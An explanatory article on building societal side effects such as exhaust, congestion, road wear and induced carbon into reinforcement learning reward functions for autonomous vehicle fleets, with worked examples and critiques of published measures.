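# Including Societal Side Effects in Reinforcement Learning Reward Functions

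## What a societal side effect is and why a learning agent ignores it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high total score. Designers write the rule that sets the score, called the reward function, and the program's behaviour depends on what that rule counts. If it counts only passengers' travel time, a fleet of driverless taxis will learn to shorten trips. Exhaust, worn asphalt and delays to other drivers do not affect the score, however much they matter to the people who live and drive nearby. Including societal side effects in a reward function means making the score count harms of this kind.

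### The elements of reinforcement learning

The learning program is the agent, and everything it acts on is the environment. At each step, the agent observes the environment's state, takes an action, and receives a number called the reward. For a single car, the state might include position and speed, and the actions might be steering and acceleration. For a routing system, the action might be choosing a street. The transition function, or dynamics, gives the probability of each possible next state for a given state and action. When the current state contains everything from the past that helps predict the next state, the setup is a Markov decision process. Training often takes place in a simulator because the agent has to make many mistakes to learn.

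The rule by which the agent picks its actions is the policy, written π. Training adjusts the policy so as to raise the expected discounted sum of rewards, which *Of Mice and Machines* (2025), a comparison of real mice with artificial agents, gives in its standard form. Written out term by term, it is:

J(π) = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … ]

Here sₜ and aₜ are the state and action at step t, r is the reward function, and E is the average over randomness in the environment and in the policy's choices. The discount factor γ, which is at least 0 and less than 1, makes later rewards count for less.

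Discounting can erase the penalty for a social harm. Suppose a routing decision contributes to road damage, and the reward function subtracts 100 points for the damage 500 steps later, when the surface fails. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, that penalty is worth about 0.66 points at the moment of the decision. With γ at 0.999, it is worth about 61. A designer can include a penalty in the reward function and lose nearly all of its effect because someone else chose γ to make training stable.

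The planning horizon, the span of time over which rewards count, has a similar influence. *Designing Societally Beneficial Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2022), a post from the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence at the University of California, Berkeley, compares a vehicle that must stay in its lane with one that must cross a contested intersection or find a route across a city. Each vehicle can have the objective "minimize travel time", but they behave differently and impose different costs on the city, which may have to pay for new signs or special lanes.

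Designers make choices like these before training starts. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022) argues that this is the main difference between reinforcement learning and other machine learning. The primary risk in reinforcement learning lies in the initial specification of the task, whereas in other machine learning it lies in a model's outputs, such as an unfair decision about a person. Designers and reviewers of a reinforcement learning system therefore have to examine its states, actions and rewards in advance. Even a system that achieves its stated goal may indirectly harm citizens.

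### Side effects and externalities

A societal side effect is a cost or benefit of the agent's behaviour that falls on people other than its operator and users. Economists call this an externality. Congestion is the standard example from transport. Psarou, Gorczyca and colleagues (2025) write in *Autonomous vehicles need social awareness to find optima in multi-agent reinforcement learning* that each additional traveller on a congested network imposes an external cost on others by lengthening their trips. A driver experiences her own delay but has no reason to count the delay she causes for everyone behind her. Externalities can also be positive, as when a fleet smooths out stop-and-go traffic and so helps drivers who are not its customers.

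The AI safety literature uses "side effect" in a somewhat different sense. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes a robot that knocks over a vase in its path while moving a box across a room, because its reward covers only the box. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) gives a similar example, in which a robot dirties a rug by pushing a box over it. It defines negative side effects as undesired effects of an agent's actions that the agent's model leaves out. Formally, a function N(ζ, E) gives the probability that one occurs when the agent follows a trajectory ζ, a sequence of states and actions, in an environment E. A second function gives the penalty for the trajectory, which depends on how much the user is willing to tolerate.

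This definition only partly overlaps with the economist's. The rug presumably belongs to the robot's owner, so dirtying it is a side effect but not an externality. A fleet operator may have a precise model of the delay its cars cause to others, but the delay is still an externality as long as the operator does not bear it. The user can say how much dirt on the rug is tolerable, but the people to ask about exhaust outside a school are not users of the system. Saisubramanian and colleagues also deal with effects that appear immediately after an action, while road wear builds up over thousands of passages.

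Amodei and colleagues saw part of this gap. They describe avoiding side effects as a proxy for avoiding negative externalities, and remark that nobody needs to avoid a side effect that everyone likes. This matters in practice because some general-purpose methods penalise any departure from a baseline state of the environment. Saisubramanian and colleagues object that such a penalty may fall on good side effects as well as bad ones. Applied to a fleet, it could discourage vehicles from smoothing traffic as well as from causing jams.

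### How training neglects bystanders

Suppose a delivery vehicle can reach its destination by Mill Street or School Street, and its reward is minus the number of minutes the trip takes. Both routes take ten minutes, so both earn −10, but on School Street the exhaust drifts across a playground. Because the reward doesn't include the exhaust, the policy's choice of street will depend on chance factors in training, such as its random starting values. More training will not teach it to avoid the playground.

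Now suppose School Street takes 9.9 minutes. The best policy under this reward function uses School Street on every trip. In a thousand trips, the operator saves 100 minutes and the playground is exposed to exhaust from a thousand vans. The best policy would be the same if the exhaust were ten times worse, because the reward function doesn't include exhaust. Amodei and colleagues write that an agent may cause major disruption to its surroundings if this brings "even a tiny advantage" on the task. In practice, random variation in travel times may hide a six-second difference from the learning algorithm, so a trained policy may not choose School Street every time. Better training would then send more vans past the playground by bringing the policy closer to the best one.

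A reward function that penalized the exhaust by the equivalent of 0.2 minutes would reverse the choice, but someone has to think of including that penalty. A human driver may avoid the school without being told to, and designers easily overlook a consideration that nobody has ever had to write down. The textbook section *Social Impact* gives the example of a delivery robot that must be as quick as possible. The robot's optimal behavior under the specified rewards can include spilling coffee on the carpet, and there are too many ways to go wrong to list them all for each task.

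Learning agents show the same neglect in city-scale simulations of real road networks. *Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers* (Psarou, Rams and colleagues, 2026) modelled 1,035 vehicles in Ingolstadt, Germany, each with four possible routes. Simulated human drivers first adjusted their choices over 300 days. The researchers then replaced 40% of them with autonomous vehicles whose reward was minus their own travel time, trained these for 10,000 simulated days, and measured the outcome over 100 more. The autonomous vehicles' trips were 3.7% shorter than those of the drivers they replaced, while the remaining human drivers' trips became 1.7% longer. When the reward also penalized each vehicle, at a modest weight, for the delay it caused others, the increase for human drivers fell to 1.1%.

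In the selfish case, average travel time across all vehicles improved by 0.5%, so an operator or city that watched only the average would have recorded a success and missed the loss to human drivers. The effect is small, and the model assumes that human drivers stop adapting once the autonomous vehicles arrive. Real drivers might recover some of the lost time by changing routes. But the effect had the same direction in a second network, the French town of Provins, and at every share of autonomous vehicles the researchers tried.

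### State, dynamics and reward

"Adding" pollution or road wear to a model can mean including it in the state the agent observes, in the dynamics the simulator computes, or in the reward function, but making only one of these changes does little.

Suppose designers let a routing agent observe the surface condition of every street but still base its reward only on trip time. Road condition is now an environment feature, meaning a quantity in the agent's observations or model of the world. The policy may well use it to avoid potholes, which slow vehicles down. But the agent gets no reward for limiting wear on streets in good condition, so it will probably send more traffic onto the best ones.

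A more detailed simulator would wear a street down slightly each time a vehicle passed and make later trips slower on worn surfaces. An agent with a long enough horizon might then learn to spread its traffic, but it would protect the road only to the extent that damage delays the operator's own vehicles. Cyclists' falls and the city's repair bill would not change its policy, because they do not affect trip times.

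Adding wear to the reward function without the other two changes also fails. If the simulator keeps every surface fixed and subtracts the same penalty c at each step whatever the agent does, then over an endless run every policy's total drops by c/(1 − γ), and the ranking of policies doesn't change. (If the run ends when the vehicle arrives, the penalty teaches the agent to hurry.) A subtler failure occurs when the simulator computes wear correctly but the agent cannot observe something the wear depends on. Suppose one street softens in hot weather and the observations don't include temperature. The agent can learn to use the street less because its average penalty is high, but it cannot learn to avoid it only on hot days.

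Saisubramanian and colleagues state that their method, in which the agent learns a penalty from feedback, requires a state representation rich enough for the agent to learn about the side effect. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) lists learning under partial observation among the field's open questions. Leaving information out can also shift a burden onto other people. In an example from CHAI's post, a vehicle with sensors pointed only at the road surface shifts responsibility for safety from the designers to pedestrians.

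Handling road wear therefore requires a simulator in which passages damage the road, observations that help the policy tell which passages do more damage, and a reward term that penalizes the damage. Even then, learning may be hard. Penalties work only if the agent can estimate which actions lead to harm, and the same post points out that it may be difficult to identify where on the path the crucial action occurs.

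Even then, designers miss some effects because they model too little of the environment. The CHAI post uses the term exogenous feedback for reactions that start outside the modelled environment and later change it. A news recommender that maximises clicks may lead editors to write more sensational headlines, although its model treats the supply of articles as fixed. A similar effect in transport is induced demand, the extra trips people make when travel becomes faster or cheaper. *Sociotechnical Specification for the Broader Impacts of Autonomous Vehicles* (Gilbert, 2022) warns that even electric autonomous vehicles could increase greenhouse gas emissions if they made traffic so efficient that roads carried twice as many cars. A simulator with a fixed number of trips, like the one for Ingolstadt, cannot produce this outcome, whatever the reward function contains.

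### From the office robot to the vehicle fleet

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (Amodei et al., 2016) treated side effects as one of five practical problems in preventing accidents, which it defined as unintended harm from badly designed machine learning systems. Its running example was an office cleaning robot. Designers can't list everything such a robot might damage, so the paper looked for general remedies. It noted that penalizing any difference from the initial state would make the robot resist changes made by other people. Comparing the outcome with what would have happened had the robot stayed passive avoids this problem, but passivity is hard to define for a robot that is already carrying a heavy box. The paper supported work on fairness, economics and policy, but treated it as separate from the accident problems it discussed.

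Researchers at Berkeley later connected the two. In February 2021, Tom Gilbert, then a doctoral candidate in machine ethics, published a paper on the political economy of reinforcement learning, with autonomous vehicles as the case study (CHAI, *Tom Gilbert Publishes Simons Institute White Paper*, 2021). A workshop on the subject followed that December at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. Its announcement, *Political Economy of Reinforcement Learning Systems (PERLS)*, lists video recommendations and opioid prescriptions after surgery among the applications that raise policy questions. In a 2022 white paper, Gilbert and colleagues proposed Reward Reports, living documents that record what a system optimises and why. That year, Gilbert and four co-authors also returned to fleets of autonomous vehicles. They observed that designers tend to regard the wider social effects of their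 vehicles as "out of scope", and they disputed this view.

Unlike a single robot's side effects, a fleet's come from one policy running in many vehicles at once, and they affect neighbourhoods and road users whom transport planners already study. Many of the relevant harms have been identified and some have established measures, so a universal penalty on change is less necessary. It becomes more important to decide whose interests count and how much, which no formula for low impact can settle.

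The designers of such a system first choose which effects should count. They then find a measurable proxy for each, build it into the environment, and either give it a weight in the reward function or set a limit that the policy must respect. Before release, they test the trained policy for gaming, where the score rises in a way that defeats its purpose, and for harms the reward function still omits. If they find a neglected harm, they return to the first step. After release, they update the measures and weights as traffic and demand change, and they document each choice so that outsiders can judge it.

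## Choosing which side effects the system should account for

Researchers who write reward functions for driving have mostly considered effects on the vehicle, its passengers and anyone it might hit. A designer who also wants to include effects on the rest of a city can choose from dozens, such as exhaust and changes in house prices. Some are easy to measure, but others are outside the agent's control or raise questions that the public has never settled.

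### What driving rewards have counted so far

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) lists what a full measure of driving would have to cover. Besides progress, collisions, fuel and the passengers' experience, the list includes effects on cyclists, pedestrians, people in other cars, the public body that maintains the roads, and the climate. The paper also examines 19 papers that applied reinforcement learning to driving. All eight research teams that explained how they arrived at their reward functions had used trial and error. They wrote a weighted sum, trained an agent, watched it drive, and changed the terms or weights until the driving satisfied them. This method corrects faults that are visible in the driving, such as swerving, but not harms that aren't, such as exhaust drifting across a playground.

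Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, sorted the reward terms in more recent driving papers into safety, progress, comfort and traffic rules. They found that designers consistently overlooked economic aspects such as fuel efficiency, despite their financial and environmental impact. Nine of the papers left out even passenger comfort.

Newer surveys show the same gap. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) covers about 100 papers that used CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The most common reward terms concerned collisions, speed and distance from the lane centre, and the survey lists no term for emissions, energy use, congestion or road wear. The usual tests would not expose the omission, because they measure "efficiency" by completion time and average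 speed. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2025) lists energy consumption and effects on traffic among the things a driving reward might include, but the reward functions it reviews cover task completion, safety, efficiency, comfort and compliance with the law. *Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025) keeps the four categories of the 2024 review. *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (2026) rewards the car for distance along the lane and for speed as a fraction of 80 km/h, and penalises it for straying from the lane centre. A final term depends on whether the car finishes the route, crashes or leaves the road.

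Most of this research concerns agents that steer and brake a single car. Such an agent can do little about congestion across a city, so it is reasonable to leave congestion out of its reward function. Leaving out fuel use is harder to defend, because the agent affects it whenever it accelerates. Routing agents, which choose streets for many vehicles, can affect much more, and a few researchers account for those effects. The Ingolstadt simulation, for example, penalised cars for delaying others.

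### Measurable, contested and undefined effects

In 2022, Gilbert, Snoswell, Dennis, McAllister and Wu proposed sorting candidate side effects through "sociotechnical specification", which means deliberating about a fleet's design in light of the political and economic setting in which it will operate. An effect is "technical" if designers only need to measure it and control for it, "sociotechnical" if someone must first explain or justify controlling it, and "social" if it has no clear definition because people have never reached a consensus.

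Local air quality is mostly a technical problem. Researchers can estimate what a vehicle emits and how many people are nearby, and a routing agent can use the result. The mining of cobalt for batteries, much of it in the developing world, is more of a social problem. A routing agent can't address it, because the choice of route doesn't change the cobalt in a battery the operator has already bought. Gilbert looks for a remedy in supply chains that are easier to defend politically and legally.

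Induced demand fits the middle category. In his doctoral dissertation, *Modes of Deliberation in Machine Ethics* (2021), Gilbert suggests splitting it into ecological, fiscal and social factors and defining measures for these after further research. One difficulty is statistical. According to Gilbert, induced demand is notoriously difficult to distinguish from latent demand, meaning trips people already wanted to make but could not. The other is deciding whether the extra trips are bad. Some of the new passengers would be teenagers and old people who cannot drive, and a fleet that discouraged every new trip would cut emissions partly by keeping them at home. *Assured Autonomy* (2020) calls the question of how to measure such impacts "as much moral and political" as technical.

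One effect can fall into two categories. If a reward term penalises exhaust according to the number of people nearby, vehicles will tend to move to streets where fewer people live. Total exposure falls, but the residents of those streets breathe more exhaust. Estimating their exposure is a technical matter, but making them bear it for everyone else's benefit needs a justification that designers can't get from an emissions model. It is therefore better for designers to categorise each part of an effect separately.

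### Local and system-wide effects, now and later

Gilbert's dissertation sorts effects by scale and by time. Local effects arise when a vehicle meets another vehicle, a pedestrian or a junction. Global effects extend to the whole transport system and the surrounding housing, businesses and environment. He treats these as ends of a continuum, and local behavior can have global effects. For example, if autonomous cars always yield, the remaining human drivers may find that driving aggressively benefits them.

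A short-term measure of side effects holds society fixed as it is now, while a long-term measure allows people, businesses and governments to adapt to the fleet. The dissertation applies this distinction to five categories: physical and economic mobility, environmental effects, local community needs, infrastructure, and private economic activity. A sixth category, traffic laws, does not divide neatly by time.

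One of its examples is an open-air market on a street that the fleet uses. Pedestrians stop whenever a vehicle comes too close, so they each visit fewer shops. Suppose 1,000 people live within reach. Each comes only if she expects to visit some minimum number of shops, and these minimums are spread evenly between zero and ten. Without the fleet, each visitor gets to five shops, so 500 people come and make 2,500 shop visits. With the fleet, each visitor gets to only four. In a short-term measure, where the same 500 people keep coming, visits fall to 2,000, a loss of 20%. Once people adjust, only 400 come, and they make 1,600 visits, a loss of 36%. If traders then give up their stalls, the loss grows further.

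The long-term figure is closer to what residents care about, but it depends on a guess about how people decide. Gilbert thinks designers should account for this uncertainty and go ahead anyway. This advice seems right for a market, where a city can count visitors each month and correct the guess, but less convincing for housing, where a wrong guess may go unnoticed until people have moved and builders have followed them.

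### Questions to ask about each effect

A designer should first ask whether the agent can influence the effect. In the white paper that proposed Reward Reports, Gilbert and colleagues say the benefits of reinforcement learning require the agent to have "sufficiently rich actions" and someone to be able to measure the important signals. A routing agent can move exhaust from one street to another, but it could learn nothing from a penalty for cobalt, because its choice of route doesn't affect cobalt use. Influence also depends on the size of the fleet. Congestion, carbon emissions and road wear all existed before autonomous vehicles, and a fleet of ten cars is too small to eliminate a city's traffic jams.

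The agent also needs a signal that arrives in time to learn from. An emissions model can give a figure at every training step, but asthma caused by the same exhaust may take years to appear in health records, so the designer has to use exhaust as a proxy for asthma. Similarly, a yearly street inspection can't show which of a million passing vehicles broke the surface, so the designer needs an estimate of the damage each time a vehicle passes.

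Knox and colleagues name passengers, nearby residents, cyclists, manufacturers, regulators and the broader public as possible stakeholders, and note that the weight of their interests may differ between regions and even for the same car in different contexts. They found no research on how to measure whether a reward function conforms to stakeholders' interests. Without a standard test, a designer can at least record who is worse off under each policy, because a citywide figure can hide their losses, as average travel time did in Ingolstadt.

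If a public body already manages the effect, it may have a definition the designer can adopt, such as an air quality standard, and records to check the model against. It may also charge for the effect. If the operator pays a road fee and the reward function subtracts that fee, a separate penalty for the same road damage counts the damage twice. Knox and colleagues call such overlaps redundant attributes. In their example, penalties for collisions and for repair costs both cover the dents in the car.

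Finally, designers need to determine how long the planning horizon must be for the effect to appear. Gilbert and colleagues give the example of a car learning to avoid obstacles. If the horizon is too short, the car may slam on the brakes just before a stop sign, which wears out the brakes and makes other drivers react defensively. If the horizon is too long, the car may crawl along to save fuel or to prepare for a congested junction miles ahead, and so provoke road rage. Neighbourhood change takes far longer than any trip, so an agent whose training episodes end on arrival cannot learn about it directly. Designers must either find a short-term proxy or leave the effect to people who periodically review the system.

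### Arguments for and against inclusion

Gilbert's dissertation contains a case for building these effects into fleets and a case against letting a reward function settle them. The case for inclusion starts from the fact that a fleet changes traffic whether or not its designers intend it to. Gilbert later compared fleets to "mobile traffic bottlenecks". The dissertation cites research showing that default routing would cause large-scale congestion. Once researchers had identified and modelled this effect, they could design routing that reduced it. Leaving congestion out of the reward function would have given it a weight of zero, so the fleet would not have been neutral.

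Gilbert adds that even a simplistic proxy is better than ignoring an effect. He cites as a precedent the Human Development Index, which combines life expectancy, education and standard of living. Economists knew it was imperfect, but it drew attention away from national output alone. He proposes a similar index for autonomous vehicles.

The precedent carries over only in part. Officials who read an index can allow for its flaws, but training pushes a policy towards whatever raises the index. The fleet could satisfy the dissertation's measure of food access without improving access. The measure counts a household as well served if the trip to good food takes only slightly longer than the trip to the nearest bad food. Suppose the limit is five extra minutes, the grocer is 15 minutes away and the burger stand is six. The fleet can satisfy the measure by cutting the grocery trip to 10 minutes,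 but also by stretching the burger trip to 11, which leaves the household no nearer to the grocer. Gilbert recognises that the system might make unhealthy food hard to reach and that people might call this paternalistic. He does not think these are good enough reasons to abandon the idea, and asks designers to build systems that can adapt to people's needs and ethical concerns.

Rewarding only shorter trips to the grocer would remove this fault, although someone would still have to decide which food is good. A crude measure is better than none when it ranks the agent's options roughly in order of the harm they actually cause. Counting the people near an exhaust pipe will usually do this, but the food measure won't whenever delaying people is easier than helping them.

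Adding terms also has practical drawbacks. Li and colleagues warn that too many make a reward function harder to tune, send the agent conflicting signals and obscure the main task. A distinction from Knox and colleagues partly answers this worry. Terms that measure outcomes people want can compete with each other without lowering the overall result, provided the weights are right, whereas terms that only encourage a style of driving, such as staying in lane, can lower it. By this reasoning, a penalty for the exhaust that people breathe is safer than a penalty for using School Street.

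The argument against including these side effects in the reward function is that they would be combined into a single score. Reinforcement learning researchers sometimes defend the reward hypothesis, the idea that maximising one cumulative number can capture everything we mean by intelligent behaviour. Gilbert objects that society handles the harms of driving in different ways. Public agencies repair potholes, people tolerate rudeness, and manslaughter is a crime. A reward function that adds these harms together measures them all on the same scale. Suppose it awards one point for each minute saved and subtracts a million points for a death. A policy that saves a minute on each of two million trips and causes one extra death then comes out a million points ahead. With a larger penalty, it would take more saved minutes to offset a death, but enough of them still would.

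Published reward functions give some reason to worry about such weights. Knox and colleagues compared a drive that ends in a crash halfway with a car that never leaves its parking space. Seven of nine reward functions scored the crash higher. Under all nine, a car that drove only as safely as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old American would score higher by driving than by staying parked, though one of the functions was written for a racing game. Better weights would correct these errors, but if researchers give the wrong weight to a crash, which everyone agrees is bad, they are unlikely to weight the decline of a street market correctly at the first attempt. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) reports that most driving rewards still merge their terms into one number and lose the relative order of the objectives.

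This objection applies only to adding all the effects together. A designer can still use a fixed limit or a strict order of priority to prevent deaths from being traded against other effects, while allowing trade-offs between minutes and fuel. Public management of an effect is also no reason to leave it out. Gilbert himself expects fleets to create potholes in particular places, as their routing concentrates traffic on roads that prove safe or fast. Even though the city would repair the potholes, the operator's software would determine where they appeared.

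His other objection is political. Residents who suffer from a service can normally boycott it or press for new zoning rules. But if a firm's software already accounts for congestion, pollution and road wear, the firm may settle these matters before the public can debate what makes a good neighbourhood. The problem is most acute with access to food and shops, because a firm that optimises travel times to businesses helps to decide which of them survive.

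Leaving shops out of the reward function does not solve this, because the routes will favour some of them anyway. Gilbert points out that unless the public decides the trade-off collectively, it will be arbitrary or a firm will decide it privately. He wants a third party, such as a public commission, to set the terms once a fleet's service area passes a certain size. In 2022, Gilbert and his co-authors wrote that fleets will probably have to become public utilities or answer to public officials, but admitted that it is unclear how firms and governments should coordinate their commitments. A commission may be slow, or may come to serve the firms it oversees, and each city may want different terms. But residents would have ways to contest a commission's decisions that they lack when a firm sets a weight in its private software.

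The political objection is therefore stronger for some effects than for others. A firm can reasonably add a penalty for exhaust on its own initiative, because public standards already treat air pollution as a harm. But it should wait for a public decision before steering shoppers from some businesses to others.

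## Measuring pollution, road wear and congestion inside the environment

To penalise an effect, designers need a number that the simulator can compute at every step. Gilbert's dissertation proposes such numbers for pollution, carbon and road wear, and invites other researchers to refine them. They need refining because an agent that minimised them as written could cut its carbon score by deterring passengers, or send traffic onto the worst roads in the city.

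The agent also has to observe whatever the effect depends on. These are the main requirements for each effect:

| Effect | What the agent needs to observe | Where the data can come from |
|---|---|---|
| Exhaust near people | Position, speed and acceleration; engine type; people near each street at that hour; wind | Census and pedestrian counts, street-level air measurements, an emission model |
| Carbon from trips | Ride requests, fares, waiting and travel times, distance driven with and without passengers | Booking records, including abandoned requests; travel surveys |
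| Road wear | Axle loads, position in the lane, surface type and condition, temperature | Vehicle weights, pavement inspections, repair records |
| Congestion | Vehicles on each street, queues, street capacity, signal timing, time of day | Road sensors, vehicle location records, a traffic simulator |
| Carbon from electricity | Energy drawn, present and forecast carbon intensity of the grid, battery charge, departure time | Meters, grid operators, carbon-data firms |

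### Exhaust near people

Gilbert's measure of local pollution gives a vehicle a small penalty every second for each person nearby. The penalty is inversely proportional to the square of the person's distance from the exhaust pipe:

Pollution cost per second = Σ 1/dᵢ²

Here dᵢ is the distance to person i. Someone 10 metres away adds 1/100 and someone 20 metres away adds 1/400. An agent with this penalty will prefer emptier streets, as intended.

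The formula contains no emission rate, so an electric car and an old diesel van get the same penalty on the same street. The agent can improve its score only by keeping away from people or spending less time near them. A long detour around the town centre scores well even though it burns more fuel and moves the exhaust to people in less crowded places. Driving past a school at 60 km/h instead of 30 halves the penalty, because the vehicle is there for half as long.

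Multiplying each second's penalty by the grams of pollutant emitted in that second corrects most of this. A detour then adds to the penalty for every extra kilometre that has anyone living beside it, and an electric car receives no penalty for exhaust. Driving past homes quickly may still score better, because many engines emit less per kilometre at a steady 60 km/h than at 30, so the speed limit has to remain a separate rule.

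The formula also has no upper limit. A person one metre from the exhaust pipe counts as much as 100 people at 10 metres, and a person at 10 centimetres counts as much as 10,000. One pedestrian walking behind a waiting car could outweigh a crowded square, and such rare encounters would dominate training. Designers can prevent this by adding a constant to the squared distance. With 1/(d² + 25), where d is the distance in metres, a person at one metre counts less than five times as much as a person at 10 metres.

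A less obvious problem at long distances is that the total depends on where the designer stops counting people. If people live evenly spread around the vehicle, the ring between 100 metres and one kilometre holds 100 times as many people as the ring between 10 and 100 metres, but each of them counts about a hundredth as much. The two rings therefore add the same amount, as does the next ring out, so the total keeps growing. A dispersion model, which estimates how wind and buildings spread the exhaust, would give a better reason for choosing a particular cutoff. Gilbert says his formula needs work on diffusion and health effects.

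### Emission models driven by speed and acceleration

The emission rate has to come from a model that responds to what the vehicle does each second. The Environmental Protection Agency built MOVES, the official US model, for states that must show they meet air quality standards. MOVES works on whole driving cycles and is too slow and complicated to run inside a training loop.

In *NeuralMOVES*, Ramirez-Sanchez, Tang and colleagues (2025) extracted second-by-second emissions figures from MOVES. They ran MOVES on five seconds of driving at constant speed, ran it again with a sixth second at a chosen acceleration, and took the difference as the emissions of the sixth second. They repeated this for about 109 million combinations of speed, acceleration, road gradient, temperature, humidity, vehicle type, fuel and vehicle age. Neural networks trained on the results take up only 2.4 megabytes and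 differ from MOVES by about 6% on average.

That error is measured against MOVES rather than real exhaust emissions, and the networks also reproduce the oddities of MOVES. The extracted data show a surge in emissions on roads that slope down at 5%, which the researchers could not explain after checking their code. A person reading a table of results would ignore this surge, but a routing agent might learn to avoid every such hill. The networks estimate only carbon dioxide. To measure pollution near a playground, designers need estimates of nitrogen oxides and fine particles, which don't rise and fall exactly with fuel use.

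Simpler models compute the engine power that a car needs and convert it to fuel. Pardo-González, Vosough and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Incentivise*, used a model of this kind to train agents that pay drivers in central Helsinki to change routes. The power has three parts, for accelerating the car, for rolling resistance and for air resistance:

Power = M a v + M g c v + ½ ρ C A v³

M is the car's mass, a its acceleration, v its speed, g gravity, c the rolling resistance, ρ the density of air, C the drag coefficient and A the frontal area. With the paper's values, a car at a steady 10 metres per second needs about 2,400 watts, and at 20 metres per second about 7,600, roughly three times as much. The printed equation multiplies rolling resistance by air resistance instead of adding them. This is probably a misprint, but anyone who copied it would get a figure 16 times higher at the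 doubled speed, and an agent trained on it would drive very slowly.

A second fault is that the model assigns no emissions to a stationary car, because every term in its power formula is multiplied by speed. Petrol engines burn fuel while they idle, and the same paper names idling as a cause of pollution. An agent trained to minimise this measure is therefore rewarded too little for keeping cars out of queues.

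The choice of emission model therefore affects what the agent learns. Ramirez-Sanchez and colleagues cite earlier work showing that optimising with different second-by-second models can lead to vastly different outcomes. They found that emissions on the steepest climbs are about four times those on the steepest descents. MOVEStar, an earlier simplified copy of MOVES, holds the road gradient fixed, so an agent trained with it could not learn to avoid hills. A sensible precaution is to train with one emission model and check the finished policy with another.

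### Carbon when people can choose whether to travel

Carbon dioxide does the same harm wherever a vehicle emits it, so distance from people no longer matters. The total number of trips does. Gilbert's measure first works out which rides people will take. A ride r happens if its value to the passenger, u(r), is at least the cost of the time plus the fare:

u(r) ≥ α t(r) + f(r)

The travel time t and fare f depend on how the operator runs the fleet, and α is the value of a minute to the passenger. The carbon measure multiplies the total length of the rides taken by a fixed emission rate per kilometre, so it includes induced demand.

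Suppose three people are considering a ride of the same length, worth $20, $14 and $9 to them. The fare is $5, and each minute of their time is worth 50 cents. If the ride takes 10 minutes, its full cost is $10, and two of them travel. If the agent lets it take 20 minutes, the full cost is $15, and only one travels. The carbon score halves because the service got worse, and a fleet that carried nobody would get the lowest score, which is the best possible.

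The person who gave up the ride might drive an older car instead and emit more than the taxi would have, but those emissions don't appear in the sum. Designers can correct for this by subtracting what passengers would have emitted without the fleet, although they have to estimate it from surveys. They can also reward the agent for what each ride is worth to the passenger beyond its cost. In the example, slowing the service costs the second passenger a $4 benefit and the first passenger $5, so it is worthwhile only if the carbon saved is worth more than $9. A designer who adds neither correction should at least set a minimum quality of service.

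The formula has two further gaps. It uses a ride length that doesn't depend on the route, so a detour adds no carbon. It also leaves out the distance a taxi drives empty on its way to the next passenger, so an operator could send empty cars back and forth across the city all day without affecting the score. Measuring all the distance the fleet drives closes both gaps.

Some of the score is also outside the agent's control. Gilbert expects the value of passengers' time to fall as autonomous vehicles spread. If a minute in the car costs them 30 cents instead of 50, the 10-minute ride costs $8, and the third person travels too. Carbon rises by half, although the agent behaves as before. *A Review on Energy, Environmental, and Sustainability Implications* (2019) treats induced demand and shifts from rail and air to road as society-level effects, separate from the behaviour of single vehicles.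 To capture induced demand, the simulator has to generate new requests in response to the service, using values of u and α that researchers estimate from past bookings.

### Road quality and repair

Gilbert gives each road segment a quality, q, that drops a little whenever a vehicle passes. When q reaches zero, the segment closes and a crew takes a week to repair it. Each segment also has a navigation cost, which might be the number of potholes a car hits or its chance of a near-collision. Designers simulate a long period of traffic and average the cost of the trips.

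The dissertation gives this cost as C = αq, where q is road quality and α is a constant. Under this formula, better roads have a higher cost, so an agent minimising it would choose the worst roads. But the text describes an agent that always takes the best roads, so the cost has to fall as quality rises. If q runs from 1 for a new surface to 0 for a closed one, C = α(1 − q) has the intended effect.

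The text also says that each pass reduces quality by "some proportion". If this means a percentage of the remaining quality, q never reaches zero, so no road ever needs repair. Each pass therefore has to subtract a fixed amount.

In the corrected model, spreading traffic evenly can make all the roads fail at once. Suppose four parallel roads join two districts, each road lasts 100,000 passes, and vehicles make 20,000 passes a week in total. (The example ignores road capacity.) An agent that always takes the best surface spreads traffic evenly, at 5,000 passes a week on each road. All four roads wear out in week 20, and nobody can get across for the next week. If vehicles instead use one road until it fails and then move to the next, one road closes every five weeks while the others stay open.

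Under either plan, the city repairs four roads every 20 weeks, and the roads vehicles drive on have an average quality of 0.5. But in the first five weeks, that average is 0.875 with even use and only 0.5 when vehicles wear out one road at a time. An agent trained on five-week episodes would choose even use, because each episode would end before the shutdown that follows. Designers could simulate years of traffic, or penalize the agent for letting several parallel roads approach failure together.

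Navigation costs don't include what the city spends on road repairs, so the reward function needs a separate term for the damage each pass does to the road. This term is easy to miss, even in research on potholes. *Navigating Potholes* (Wang, Piersall and colleagues, 2026) trained an agent to choose a car's speed and lane position as it approaches a pothole. Each episode ended after a single pothole, and the reward covered efficient passage, rear-end collisions, comfort and damage to the car, but not damage to the road. The agent avoided the pothole 92.5% of the time when it had room to steer around it.

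### Axle loads and repeated wheel paths

The damage a vehicle does to a road in one pass depends mostly on its weight. By a rule of thumb in road engineering, damage increases with roughly the fourth power of the load on each axle, so ten times the load does about 10,000 times the damage. A penalty for wear should therefore add up (load/10)⁴ over the vehicle's axles, with loads in tonnes, and multiply the sum by the fragility of the street.

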